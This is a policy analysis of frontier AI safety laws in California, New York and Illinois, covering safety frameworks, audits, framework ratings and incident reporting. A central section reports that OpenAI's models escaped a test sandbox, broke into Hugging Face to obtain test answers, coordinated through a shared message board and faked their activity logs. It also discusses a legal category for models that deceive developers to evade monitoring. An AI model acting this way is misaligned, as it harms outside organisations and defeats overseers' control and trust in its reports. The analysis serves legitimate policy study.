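Industry groups objected to the protocol itself. The AI Alliance Association told IAPP that developers can't foresee every harm their products might cause, and that the act would create a "reporting and compliance bureaucracy" that distracted companies from their existing work on risk. The complaint about foresight applies best to the release ban, which would have required developers to judge a model's danger before anyone had used it, and much less to a requirement that they record and publish their own tests.

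### SB 53 between July and September 2025

By July 2025, SB 53 required a safety and security protocol but contained no release ban and no duty of reasonable care. The July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shows that some weaker versions of SB 1047's duties were still in the bill or being added to it.

SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. The committee's July amendments instead required developers to disclose whether they could do so during a critical incident, which staff stressed was "a disclosure requirement only". The enacted law doesn't mention shutdown, but it requires a company's framework to describe how the company responds to critical safety incidents, and the company may choose to discuss shutdown there.

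The release ban changed in a similar way. Under the July text, a developer could release a model that posed a catastrophic risk, but its transparency report had to explain why and how it made that decision and describe the limitations of the tests it relied on. The final law requires the developer to publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and to describe in its framework how it considers them when deciding on a release. The developer doesn't have to justify releasing any particular model.

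The audits the committee added in July were weaker than SB 1047's because they would have checked only whether a company complied with its own protocol. They weren't due to start until 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, and the September amendments removed them.

Those amendments also renamed the protocol a "frontier AI framework" but left its definition unchanged, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks." Meta's safety policy is also titled "Frontier AI Framework", but staff did not explain the choice of name, and by then "framework" was the usual word for these documents.

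The wording around the definition changed more. In July, the bill required the protocol to describe the company's tests, safeguards and security "in specific detail". The California Legislature's enacted text, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires the framework to describe how the company "approaches" ten topics, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, the security of its model weights and the risks of using its models internally. CalChamber and its allies thanked Wiener for changing the required level of detail.

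One change, however, strengthened the requirement. The July text required developers to "write, implement" and publish a protocol, while the final version requires them to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. "Implement" arguably covered compliance already, but the added words make it harder for a company to argue that its framework is only a statement of aims.

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) keeps the duty of care only in a finding. The finding says the legislature wants more transparency, but that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. Findings explain why a legislature acted and don't impose duties, so nobody can sue a company for ignoring this one.

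### Illinois restores the audit

Illinois SB 315 has the same kind of framework as California's law and adds an audit. According to Morrison Foerster's summary of the signed act, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), large frontier developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. This requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first counts as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor must be competent in frontier model safety, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Neither California nor New York law has an equivalent audit requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

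The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the governor's signature, gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. To protect its secrets, the company may require the auditor to read the materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must say whether the company "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. The wording of these requirements is very close to SB 1047's audit clause.

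Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a step from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The verification is independent, but it covers compliance with a section of the act that mostly requires companies to write, publish and follow documents. Under SB 1047, an auditor would have had to examine whether the developer took reasonable care and whether it had released something unreasonably dangerous. An Illinois auditor who found that a company had perfectly followed a poor framework would have to report that it had complied.

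The audit is more than a procedural check in one respect, because the same section of the engrossed bill bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company published a reassuring summary of its biological weapons tests but the full results were alarming, the auditor could compare the two and would have to report the difference.

In Illinois, the duty to have a framework also starts on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the act takes effect, so the first audits will cover a duty that has only just begun. The auditors will probably review frameworks that companies have already written for California. Companies can satisfy parts of the state laws by following an equivalent federal regime, but Illinois protects its audit requirement by accepting only a federal regime that requires independent audits.

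### The duties compared

| Text | Publish | Follow | Yearly outside audit | Shut down | Refrain from release | Protect whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text (vetoed 2024) | Redacted protocol | Yes, "as written" | From 2026 | Must be able to | If there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Employees, contractors, unpaid advisers |
| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | Redacted protocol | Yes | Apparently not | No | If there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Apparently not |
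| SB 53 after the July 2025 amendments | Redacted protocol | Yes | From 2030 | Must disclose whether it can | No, but must explain releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk | Employees and contractors |
| SB 53 as enacted | Framework | Yes | No | No | No | Employees who work on safety incident risks |
| New York law as amended in 2026 | Framework | Yes | No | No | No | Apparently not |
| Illinois SB 315 | Framework, from 2028 | Yes, from 2028 | From 2028 | No | No | Employees who work on safety incident risks |

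Whistleblower protections also narrowed. SB 1047 would have protected someone who reported an unreasonable risk from any of the company's AI models, even if the company had broken no law. SB 53 protects a smaller group that excludes outside testers and auditors, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out in September.

### What the state now checks

Committee staff explained the change in that analysis by noting that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". Developers have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk. A company whose framework skipped one of the ten topics would be breaking the law, but one that wrote under "third parties" that it does not use any would seem to have described its approach.

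A company's framework might test each new model for help with biological weapons by giving it one multiple-choice quiz, and allow release if the model gets fewer than 95 percent of the answers right. Most experts would call this a bad test. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have argued that the company had not taken reasonable care, and could have used competitors' better protocols as evidence. Under SB 53, the company has followed its framework if it gives the quiz, respects the 95 percent limit and reports the score honestly. If it skips the quiz before a rushed release, it has broken the framework and faces a civil penalty.

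The law therefore works a bit like a contract written by only one side. The state can enforce the terms and punish lies about them, but it has no power to say they are too weak.

### The case for holding companies to their own words

AI testing changes faster than legislatures act. If California had written a list of required tests into SB 1047 in 2024, many would be obsolete by now. The legislature would have to pass a bill to replace each one, but a company can revise its framework whenever it learns something new. Newsom had asked in his veto message for rules that keep pace with the technology.

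The law also makes voluntary promises binding. Anthropic argued in its letter to the committee that without SB 53, companies with increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. A company that keeps its promises while its rivals quietly drop theirs spends money and time that they do not. If all of them must publish a framework and follow it, none can quietly drop its promises. The duty also applies to companies that never signed the Seoul commitments, if they are large enough and within the state's jurisdiction.

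Publication has some value even without enforcement. The governor's working group compared AI with the tobacco industry, where companies knew that smoking caused cancer and concealed it. An AI company that has to publish its risk assessments can't do the same without lying, and lying about catastrophic risk is itself a violation. Outsiders can also compare two frameworks and ask why one company tests for something the other ignores.

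The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that supporters saw the law as a critical first step.

### The case against

If a company can break the law only by departing from its framework, a vague framework is the safest legally. A company can break the promise "We will not release a model that scores above 40 percent," but not "We may consider delaying release, as appropriate." SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what would count as violating one's own framework, so companies have a reason to leave out numerical limits.

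CalChamber, on the other side, complained that $1 million was excessive for "a possible paperwork error" and would punish good-faith developers for technical mistakes. If companies believe this, the effect on their drafting is the same, since more precise commitments create more opportunities for technical mistakes.

The other weakness is that a company can change its framework at any time and has 30 days to publish a material change, with a justification. Suppose its framework forbids releasing a certain kind of model without a new filter, and the filter isn't working on 1 March. The company deletes the rule that day, releases the model on 2 March and publishes the change on 30 March. This seems to satisfy the deadline, but if the old framework was still on the company's website on 2 March, a regulator could call that a misleading statement about compliance. The law sets no standard for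 the justification, so "we reassessed the risk" might be enough.

Frameworks can also contain exceptions that depend on competitors. Stelling and colleagues found these in several of the documents they read:

- Google DeepMind's allows the company to take into account how little risk a model adds compared with competitors' models.
- Meta's strictest threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" enable a dangerous scenario.
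- Anthropic's said it might lower its required safeguards if a rival without equivalent ones had already created the risk, though it would then also press the US government to regulate.

A law that makes companies follow their frameworks also lets them use the exceptions in those frameworks. If one company lowers its standards, others may be able to lower theirs without breaking any promise.

### How good the published frameworks are

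The strength of this approach depends on what companies write in their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one after Seoul. They first published the study in December 2025 and later revised it.

The researchers took 65 criteria from established risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped them into four equally weighted areas. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100 percent, where 0 means the framework doesn't mention the subject, 50 means moderate coverage with important gaps, and 100 means an exemplary commitment. Vague wording scored lower than firm promises. One researcher scored three of the areas, another scored the fourth, and two more checked the results for consistency. The team published its reasons for all 780 scores.

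Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, got 24, Meta 21 and Google DeepMind 20. Cohere was last with 8. The median was 18 percent. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54 percent, the score of a hypothetical company that copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion.

| Area | Highest score | Median | Peer ceiling |
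|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | OpenAI, 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | OpenAI, 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | Anthropic, 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | Anthropic, 49% | 20% | 75% |

Governance has the largest gap between the median and the ceiling. Board committees, risk officers and internal auditors are routine in banking, so companies could adopt them now, but most frameworks don't mention them. Even the ceiling is low for risk analysis, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do it well for AI.

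The companies scored lowest on the if-then promise itself. Every company scored below 25 percent on stating, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk it would accept. The median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6 percent, and companies mostly offered research plans. Most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" for pausing. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 percent on setting out how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, but they were much clearer about who makes that decision than about what would lead them not to proceed.

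These numbers call for some caution. The benchmark is deliberately aspirational, and the researchers say low scores may be natural in such a young field. They scored documents, so a careful company that writes little down would score lower than a careless one that writes well. The scores also don't measure whether the commitments would work. Small differences in score are not meaningful. If the criteria had equal weight, a disagreement of one 25-point step on a single criterion would move the total by about 0.4 points, so three such disagreements could reverse the order of Anthropic and OpenAI. The study also discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write the framework that came third.

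Other raters rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent because it also counts factors such as safety research and the reports companies publish about their models. A score based only on the frameworks is more relevant to judging SB 53, though, because the law requires companies to follow their frameworks.

#### Revisions so far

Several companies have already rewritten their frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues compared some of the versions. Between its February 2025 draft and its final version in August, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. It also removed specific capability thresholds. By then xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds in cybersecurity tests.

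Google DeepMind made some of its thresholds less exact. One had referred to AI research speeding up to, for example, twice the rate of 2020 to 2024, while the next version refers to research "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Neither company explained its changes well enough for outsiders to tell whether it had learned something or lowered its standards. Both revised their frameworks before SB 53 took effect. The law's requirement for a published justification would at least have produced an explanation.

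In February 2026, a month after SB 53 came into force, Anthropic released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which removed the promise to pause unilaterally that had made the 2023 policy distinctive. Anthropic could drop the promise and still comply with SB 53 because it published a long explanation, as the law requires of a company that changes its framework.

The law may not have applied to that document. Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, but Stelling and colleagues scored the older policy because it was more comprehensive. A company could in principle keep an ambitious voluntary policy for the public and a plainer document for the state, and argue that only the plainer one is binding. A regulator might answer that misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk are illegal wherever a company makes them, but no court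 has had to decide the question.

The researchers say a framework can help a company learn how to manage risks that nobody fully understands, or it can let outsiders hold the company to account. Flexible wording is sensible for the first purpose but defeats the second. They conclude that the current documents are better suited to learning, whereas SB 53 uses them for accountability.

### Verdict

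Like "catastrophic risk", the safety framework changed in function. SB 1047 came closest to keeping the framework's 2023 purpose, and added an outside standard that the companies had never accepted. In the enacted laws, the framework is a public statement that the state can hold a company to, which doesn't have to include a promise to stop.

The content also narrowed. All three laws omit the shutdown duty and the release ban, and only Illinois keeps the audit. The obligation became stronger in one way, because large developers must now publish a framework and follow it, whereas the Seoul commitments were voluntary. The value of this requirement depends on how specific companies are willing to be, and the scores suggest that most were not very specific even before breaking a promise could cost them money.

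## Critical safety incident and its first test

Companies write their own frameworks, but SB 53 itself lists the events they must report to the state, which it calls "critical safety incidents". Every frontier developer must report them, including those below the $500 million revenue threshold. New York and Illinois use an identical definition, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI.

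The definition had its first test in July 2026, seven months after SB 53 took effect, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company. California officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in.

### The four categories

The September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection sets out four kinds of reportable incident:

1. *Weights.* Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
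2. *Catastrophe.* A catastrophic risk, in the law's sense of the term, turns into actual harm.
3. *Loss of control.* The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. *Deception.* A frontier model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

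The catastrophe category requires more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. For the model-weights and loss-of-control categories, one injured person is enough. Only the deception category can apply before any harm has occurred.

Under SB 53, a developer would have to report a model that escaped its control and disabled a hospital's equipment, injuring one patient. Oddly, if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would have no duty under the law to tell California until the theft led to an injury or to damage on a catastrophic scale.

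### Deadlines, and what a report contains

| Text | Ordinary deadline | If there is imminent danger to life |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text (vetoed 2024) | 72 hours | No separate deadline |
| SB 53 | 15 days | 24 hours |
| New York and Illinois laws | 72 hours | 24 hours |

California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. The report goes to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, while the 24-hour notice goes to whichever authority suits the emergency, such as the police. In a letter reproduced by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, CalChamber and two other trade groups called the 15-day limit inflexible because a company might not know all the facts by then. However, SB 53 lets a developer amend its report later.

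The report can be very short. Under the statute, as the legal research site Counsel Stack reproduces it, the state's form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. The public can't obtain the reports through a records request, but officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. An anonymised, aggregated summary of the reports will come out each year, starting in January 2027.

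### How deception became a legal category

AI safety researchers worried about deceptive models well before any legislature did. Developers learn what a model is like mostly by testing and monitoring it. If a model hid what it was doing, or behaved well only when it expected someone to be watching, the tests would make it look safer than it was.

President Biden's 2023 executive order introduced the idea to American policy by listing evasion of human control through deception as one of three examples of a dangerous capability. SB 1047 had no deception category. Its reportable events covered autonomous behaviour and failed controls, whether or not deception was involved.

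Biden's order included the ability to deceive in its test for which models the government wanted to know about. SB 53 also covers deception, but only as something a model has already done to its own developer. The resemblance is only weak evidence of borrowing, since by 2025 the idea was common in research papers and company policies.

This category does not require an injury, for good reason. Most of SB 53's other duties depend on the developer's own account of its models, including its risk assessments and descriptions of safeguards. A model that deceives its developer could make that account inaccurate without the company knowingly making a false statement.

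The exclusion for evaluations also makes sense. Suppose a company gives a model a task that it can complete only by lying about its work, to see whether it will lie. If the company had to report every lie, it would have a reason to run fewer such tests. The exclusion wouldn't apply if the same model, while doing routine programming, deleted log entries to hide from engineers that it had used forbidden files. The company would still have to decide whether the episode showed materially increased catastrophic risk.

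### The September 2025 cuts

The September amendments narrowed the weights and loss-of-control categories. Committee staff wrote that the amendments limited certain incident categories to those that "actually result in harm". According to the online explainer *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, the amendments added the words "death or bodily injury" to both categories.

Wiener's office had described the bill differently. A California State Senate press release, written when the bill still had "safety and security protocols", gave major cyberattacks and "loss of model control" as examples of what companies would have to report, but didn't mention injuries.

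The change attracted a little criticism at the time. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, published in December 2025, objected that three of the four incident types required injury or death to have already happened, though damage of more than $1 billion would also satisfy one of them. It also reported that Wiener, at a press event that November, had seemed unfamiliar with significant revisions to his own bill. If so, he may not have fully understood how the cuts affected incident reporting.

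The usual reason for mandatory reporting is that companies know things governments don't. Requiring reports only after an injury undermines that rationale. Arnold and Llerena write that governments would presumably like the information before mass harm occurs, and would hear about a disaster that kills dozens of people anyway.

### The Hugging Face break-in

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data sets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

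OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability. To measure this accurately, it had turned off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers and confined them to a test environment that was supposed to have no access to the open internet. The models found a way out. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test and broke in to get them. Nobody had told them to leave the test environment or attack another company. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

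In late August, METR and Redwood Research published more details from an investigation that OpenAI had allowed them to carry out. According to Mission Local's summary, agents inside OpenAI's systems had left messages for each other on a shared board. About 1,200 agents found the board, and some 700 took part in the attack. The agents had also faked parts of their own activity logs.

The investigation covered only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards were or how well it had responded.

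Anthropic and Meta made similar disclosures within days of OpenAI's in July, reporting that their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. KQED asked that month how many other companies had had similar incidents and chosen not to disclose them, and nobody in Sacramento or Washington could answer.

### Applying the categories

Arnold and Llerena went through the definition within days of OpenAI's disclosure. Three of the four categories were easy to rule out.

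| Category | What it requires | The Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Death or bodily injury from tampering or theft | No known injury |
| Catastrophe | More than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage | Limited financial harm, no known casualties |
| Loss of control | Death or bodily injury | Models acted outside their developer's control, but nobody was physically hurt |
| Deception | Deceiving the developer, outside a test for it, with materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

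The loss-of-control row shows the effect of the September amendments most clearly. Without the injury condition, the event would probably have been reportable, with little room for dispute.

The deception category has three conditions, and the incident has to meet all of them.

#### Deceiving the developer

In July, Arnold and Llerena thought this could be argued either way. The models had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, but they may have just been using every available means to solve the task. Nobody outside the company knew whether the models had tried to hide their actions. The faked activity logs that METR and Redwood described a month later make a much stronger case, because falsifying a log is a direct way to defeat monitoring.

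#### Outside an evaluation designed to elicit it

The models escaped during a test, and KQED concluded that the law "expressly excludes" that kind of evaluation. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly. OpenAI had designed the test to bring out hacking skill on a set task in a controlled environment and, as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, hadn't planned for an attack on a real company.

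Their reading fits the wording better, because the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deception. OpenAI could still answer that any test of hacking ability is partly a test of getting around controls.

#### Materially increased catastrophic risk

Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest condition to meet. Better hacking skills raise the possible damage, but so do most improvements in AI models. An incident with limited costs and no injuries is also far below the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

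A reasonable counterargument is that the models took two of the routes to disaster named in the definition of catastrophic risk in a single episode, carrying out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evading their developer's control. The damage fell short of the scale in the definition, but that depended partly on the target. If the test answers had been stored on a hospital network, the same behaviour might have injured people. A regulator could say that the incident "demonstrates" a higher risk because it showed people a danger they had underestimated. OpenAI could reply that showing a risk exists is different from showing that it has increased.

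The incident might therefore have been reportable, but a company with competent lawyers could easily conclude that it wasn't. Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that a developer has to settle all these questions before it knows whether it must report, even though reports are meant to give officials the information they need to settle them.

### What the state said

On 10 August, the Assembly privacy committee held a hearing about the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. His conclusion was firmer than Arnold and Llerena's, and he gave it before METR and Redwood published their findings about the logs.

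Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, raised a broader concern. "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," she said. Compliance is difficult to check because the law lets developers decide whether an event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and the state isn't told about events they decide don't qualify. A lack of reports could therefore mean either that no incidents occurred or that companies read the definition narrowly. The first annual summary will at least show whether the office has reviewed any reports.

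A spokesperson for the office defended the outcome to Mission Local, saying the law was never meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. This is true and sensible, since California's AI safety officials wouldn't need to know if criminals broke into an AI company's payroll system. But here the company's own models carried out the attack, which is much closer to the law's subject than a payroll breach. The spokesperson's argument explains why the law has a reporting threshold but doesn't justify where it is set.

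Even if OpenAI had filed a report, the public would have learned less from it than from the company's voluntary account. Officials would have received a few sentences in confidence. Arnold and Llerena list questions that a report of this kind would leave open, including

- how hard the test environment was to escape,
- what instructions and incentives the models had,
- how long the company took to notice,
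- whether there had been earlier warning signs.

Under the reporting section, the Office of Emergency Services can receive and review reports but can't investigate or demand answers. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced his own investigation into the attack.

### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

In July, Wiener told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong. By September he was arguing that the vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have done better because it had several ways for an incident to qualify. "I believe this incident would have been covered by SB 1047", he told Mission Local.

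The bill's text mostly supports him. The late version from the California Legislature would have required a developer to report each "artificial intelligence safety incident" affecting a covered model. Such an incident had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm by one of four routes:

- the model acting autonomously in a way that no user had requested,
- theft, escape or unauthorised release of its weights,
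- a critical failure of the developer's controls,
- unauthorised use of the model to cause critical harm.

The break-in fits two of the four routes. The models did something nobody had asked for, and OpenAI's controls failed badly enough for the models to reach another company's systems. None of the four required an injury or proof of deception, and evaluations were not exempt.

The condition about increased risk is the weak point in Wiener's argument. It resembles the last condition in SB 53's deception category, so OpenAI could have disputed it in the same way. OpenAI would have had a harder time, though, because the deadline also ran from when a developer learned facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, even if it wasn't certain. Both texts also apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and outsiders can rarely confirm whether a model exceeds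 that threshold. Wiener is probably right, but "would have" is slightly too strong.

It is unclear whether SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that the bill would have let the state start on mandatory audits and on duties to prevent such incidents. A former OpenAI employee estimated that it would have advanced state AI policy by about two years. But the bill banned the use of unreasonably dangerous models except to evaluate them, so OpenAI could lawfully have run a test of this kind. The company would have had to take reasonable care, and a court could have examined whether it did.

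Newsom's office replied that he had since signed SB 53, which it said "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it. On 21 August 2026, a month after disclosing the break-in, the company asked for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

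OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or under evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The company also asked for stronger security requirements throughout development.

The proposed definition closely fits the Hugging Face attack and may be too narrow. In July, OpenAI had also disclosed that a different unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. That incident might not qualify, because posting on a public site doesn't necessarily expose anyone's secrets. A model that deceived its developer without involving another organisation wouldn't qualify either. Still, the proposal would drop the injury condition for incidents like the Hugging Face attack, and it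 would apply before release, when the most capable models often run with the fewest safeguards.

Observers disagreed about the company's motives. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, head of an AI control company, who thought the extra compliance costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors but added that the rules might be necessary anyway. OpenAI had made a similar point against state rules in 2025, when it wrote to Newsom that large firms can absorb compliance costs and early-stage teams often can't.

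Calvin found OpenAI's claim to have supported SB 53 "a little funny", given how the company had behaved at the time, but he welcomed the request. He wrote that the idea that a model could be dangerous before its release was still new to many policymakers, and that it helped for them to hear it from OpenAI.

The request arrived in the last days of the legislative session, and SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident was still unchanged in December.

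### Proposals to widen reporting

Arnold and Llerena want reporting to depend on how much the government would learn from an event. Developers would report unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or cyberattacks, and security failures, whether or not anyone was hurt. Model theft and loss of control would always be reportable. An agency could refine the list by regulation and investigate.

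More reports would mean more work for companies, so they also suggest ways to reduce it. A developer could send a brief notice first and a full account after containing the problem. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports, which companies could sometimes combine and anonymise. The brief notice also helps with CalChamber's complaint about the 15 days, since it doesn't require all the facts. The main drawback is that a broad list could overwhelm an agency with reports of minor misbehaviour, so the power to adjust the list is important.

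Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, agree that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information on serious incidents. One of the writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, so the report's advice may reach the officials who run the reporting system more directly than most advice does.

In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, including the "kill switch", according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). The recommendations followed on 18 November, in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They include expanded incident reporting, independent testing and a state power to order the immediate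 shutdown of a dangerous model, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

Legislators were already planning their own bills. At another oversight hearing on 27 October, Bauer-Kahan promised a comprehensive package for the next session (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*).

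Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the first bill, AB 1, on 7 December. Its sponsors include Encode and the Secure AI Project, which also sponsored SB 53. Her summary of the bill, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), describes wider coverage of incidents, which would include the summer's loss-of-control events. Developers would have 24 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or to make a company disclose information about one.

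According to her summary, it is "unclear" whether the Hugging Face attack met SB 53's threshold. That is closer to Arnold and Llerena's reading than to the answer her committee heard in August.

AB 1 would change much more than reporting. In *RTFB*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) describes it as SB 53 with actual enforcement and outside evaluators embedded in the companies. It would also lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, the EU's figure. The legislature has not yet voted on any of these changes.

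### Verdict

The definition of "critical safety incident" narrowed on its way into law. SB 1047 would have covered escaped weights, autonomous behaviour and failed controls once they raised the risk of disaster. SB 53 covers theft of weights and loss of control only after someone has been hurt. For deception, SB 53 requires no injury. It keeps the safety researchers' idea that a model misleading its overseers is itself a warning, but adds conditions that a developer can easily dispute.

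The narrowing also changed the purpose of reporting. The state was supposed to learn about dangerous behaviour early enough to act on it, but with three of the four categories tied to actual harm, the system mostly records accidents. In its first test, OpenAI's models escaped the company's control and attacked another company, and the state learned what had happened because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

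## How the wording spread to New York, Illinois and other states

New York and Illinois had both enacted California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident by the time Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's models. Legislators in both states had started from other texts, some of which were broader.

A state bill's vocabulary usually shows which California bill it drew on. "Critical harm" and "safety and security protocol" point to SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, while "catastrophic risk" and "frontier AI framework" point to SB 53, whose wording was not final until September 2025. New York and Illinois both began with SB 1047's terms and ended with SB 53's.

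### New York's June bill

Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, carried the RAISE Act, which the New York legislature passed in June 2025. That version was finished three months before SB 53, and its main terms were those of SB 1047. Some accounts get this order wrong. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), for example, describes Bores as having built on SB 53, which is true only of New York's current law.

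That month, MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* predicted a "tsunami" of lobbying like the one against SB 1047, and noted that Hochul might not decide until New Year's Eve. She decided on 19 December.

### What the governor changed

Hochul is the only participant whose request for changes is on record. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* credits her chapter amendments with bringing the New York text close to California's. The negotiations were private, so it isn't clear who suggested replacing the bill with California's text instead of trimming it. In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson cites the company's work with lawmakers in California and New York on safety frameworks and penalties, but the statement doesn't connect OpenAI to any particular clause.

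The Assembly's version of the amendment, A 9449, appeared the day before the 2026 session opened, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Gounardes's Senate version, S 8828, is dated 8 January.

| | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | New York law as amended | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which companies have the heavier duties | Over $100 million a year spent on computing | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
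| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | No | No |
| Transparency report for each new model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Filing on who owns the company | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |

New York's drafters copied even parts of SB 53 that have no legal effect. The California Legislature opened SB 53 by declaring that California leads the world in AI through companies large and small and the state's "remarkable public and private universities". S 8828 opens with the same sentence about New York. Both bills then list wildfire forecasting, a more pressing subject in California than in New York, among the benefits of AI.

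New York's findings leave out California's references to its working group, the value of whistleblowers (whom New York's law doesn't protect) and the possibility that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risk.

#### What New York kept

The rewrite kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which takes effect in New York in January. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, had set the same deadline with the same trigger, a reasonable belief that an incident had happened.

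According to the New York State Senate's text, a developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred *or* within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. If engineers see worrying logs on Monday and confirm on Friday that a model had been deceiving them, the company could argue that the 72 hours began on Friday, because the law allows either date.

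New York also requires more of the published framework than California does. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it "approaches" ten topics, while S 8828 requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, much as California's bill did until September 2025. A company that writes a single framework for both states will have to satisfy New York, so trade groups may have lost part of what they won in California if the New York authorities treat the difference in wording as real.

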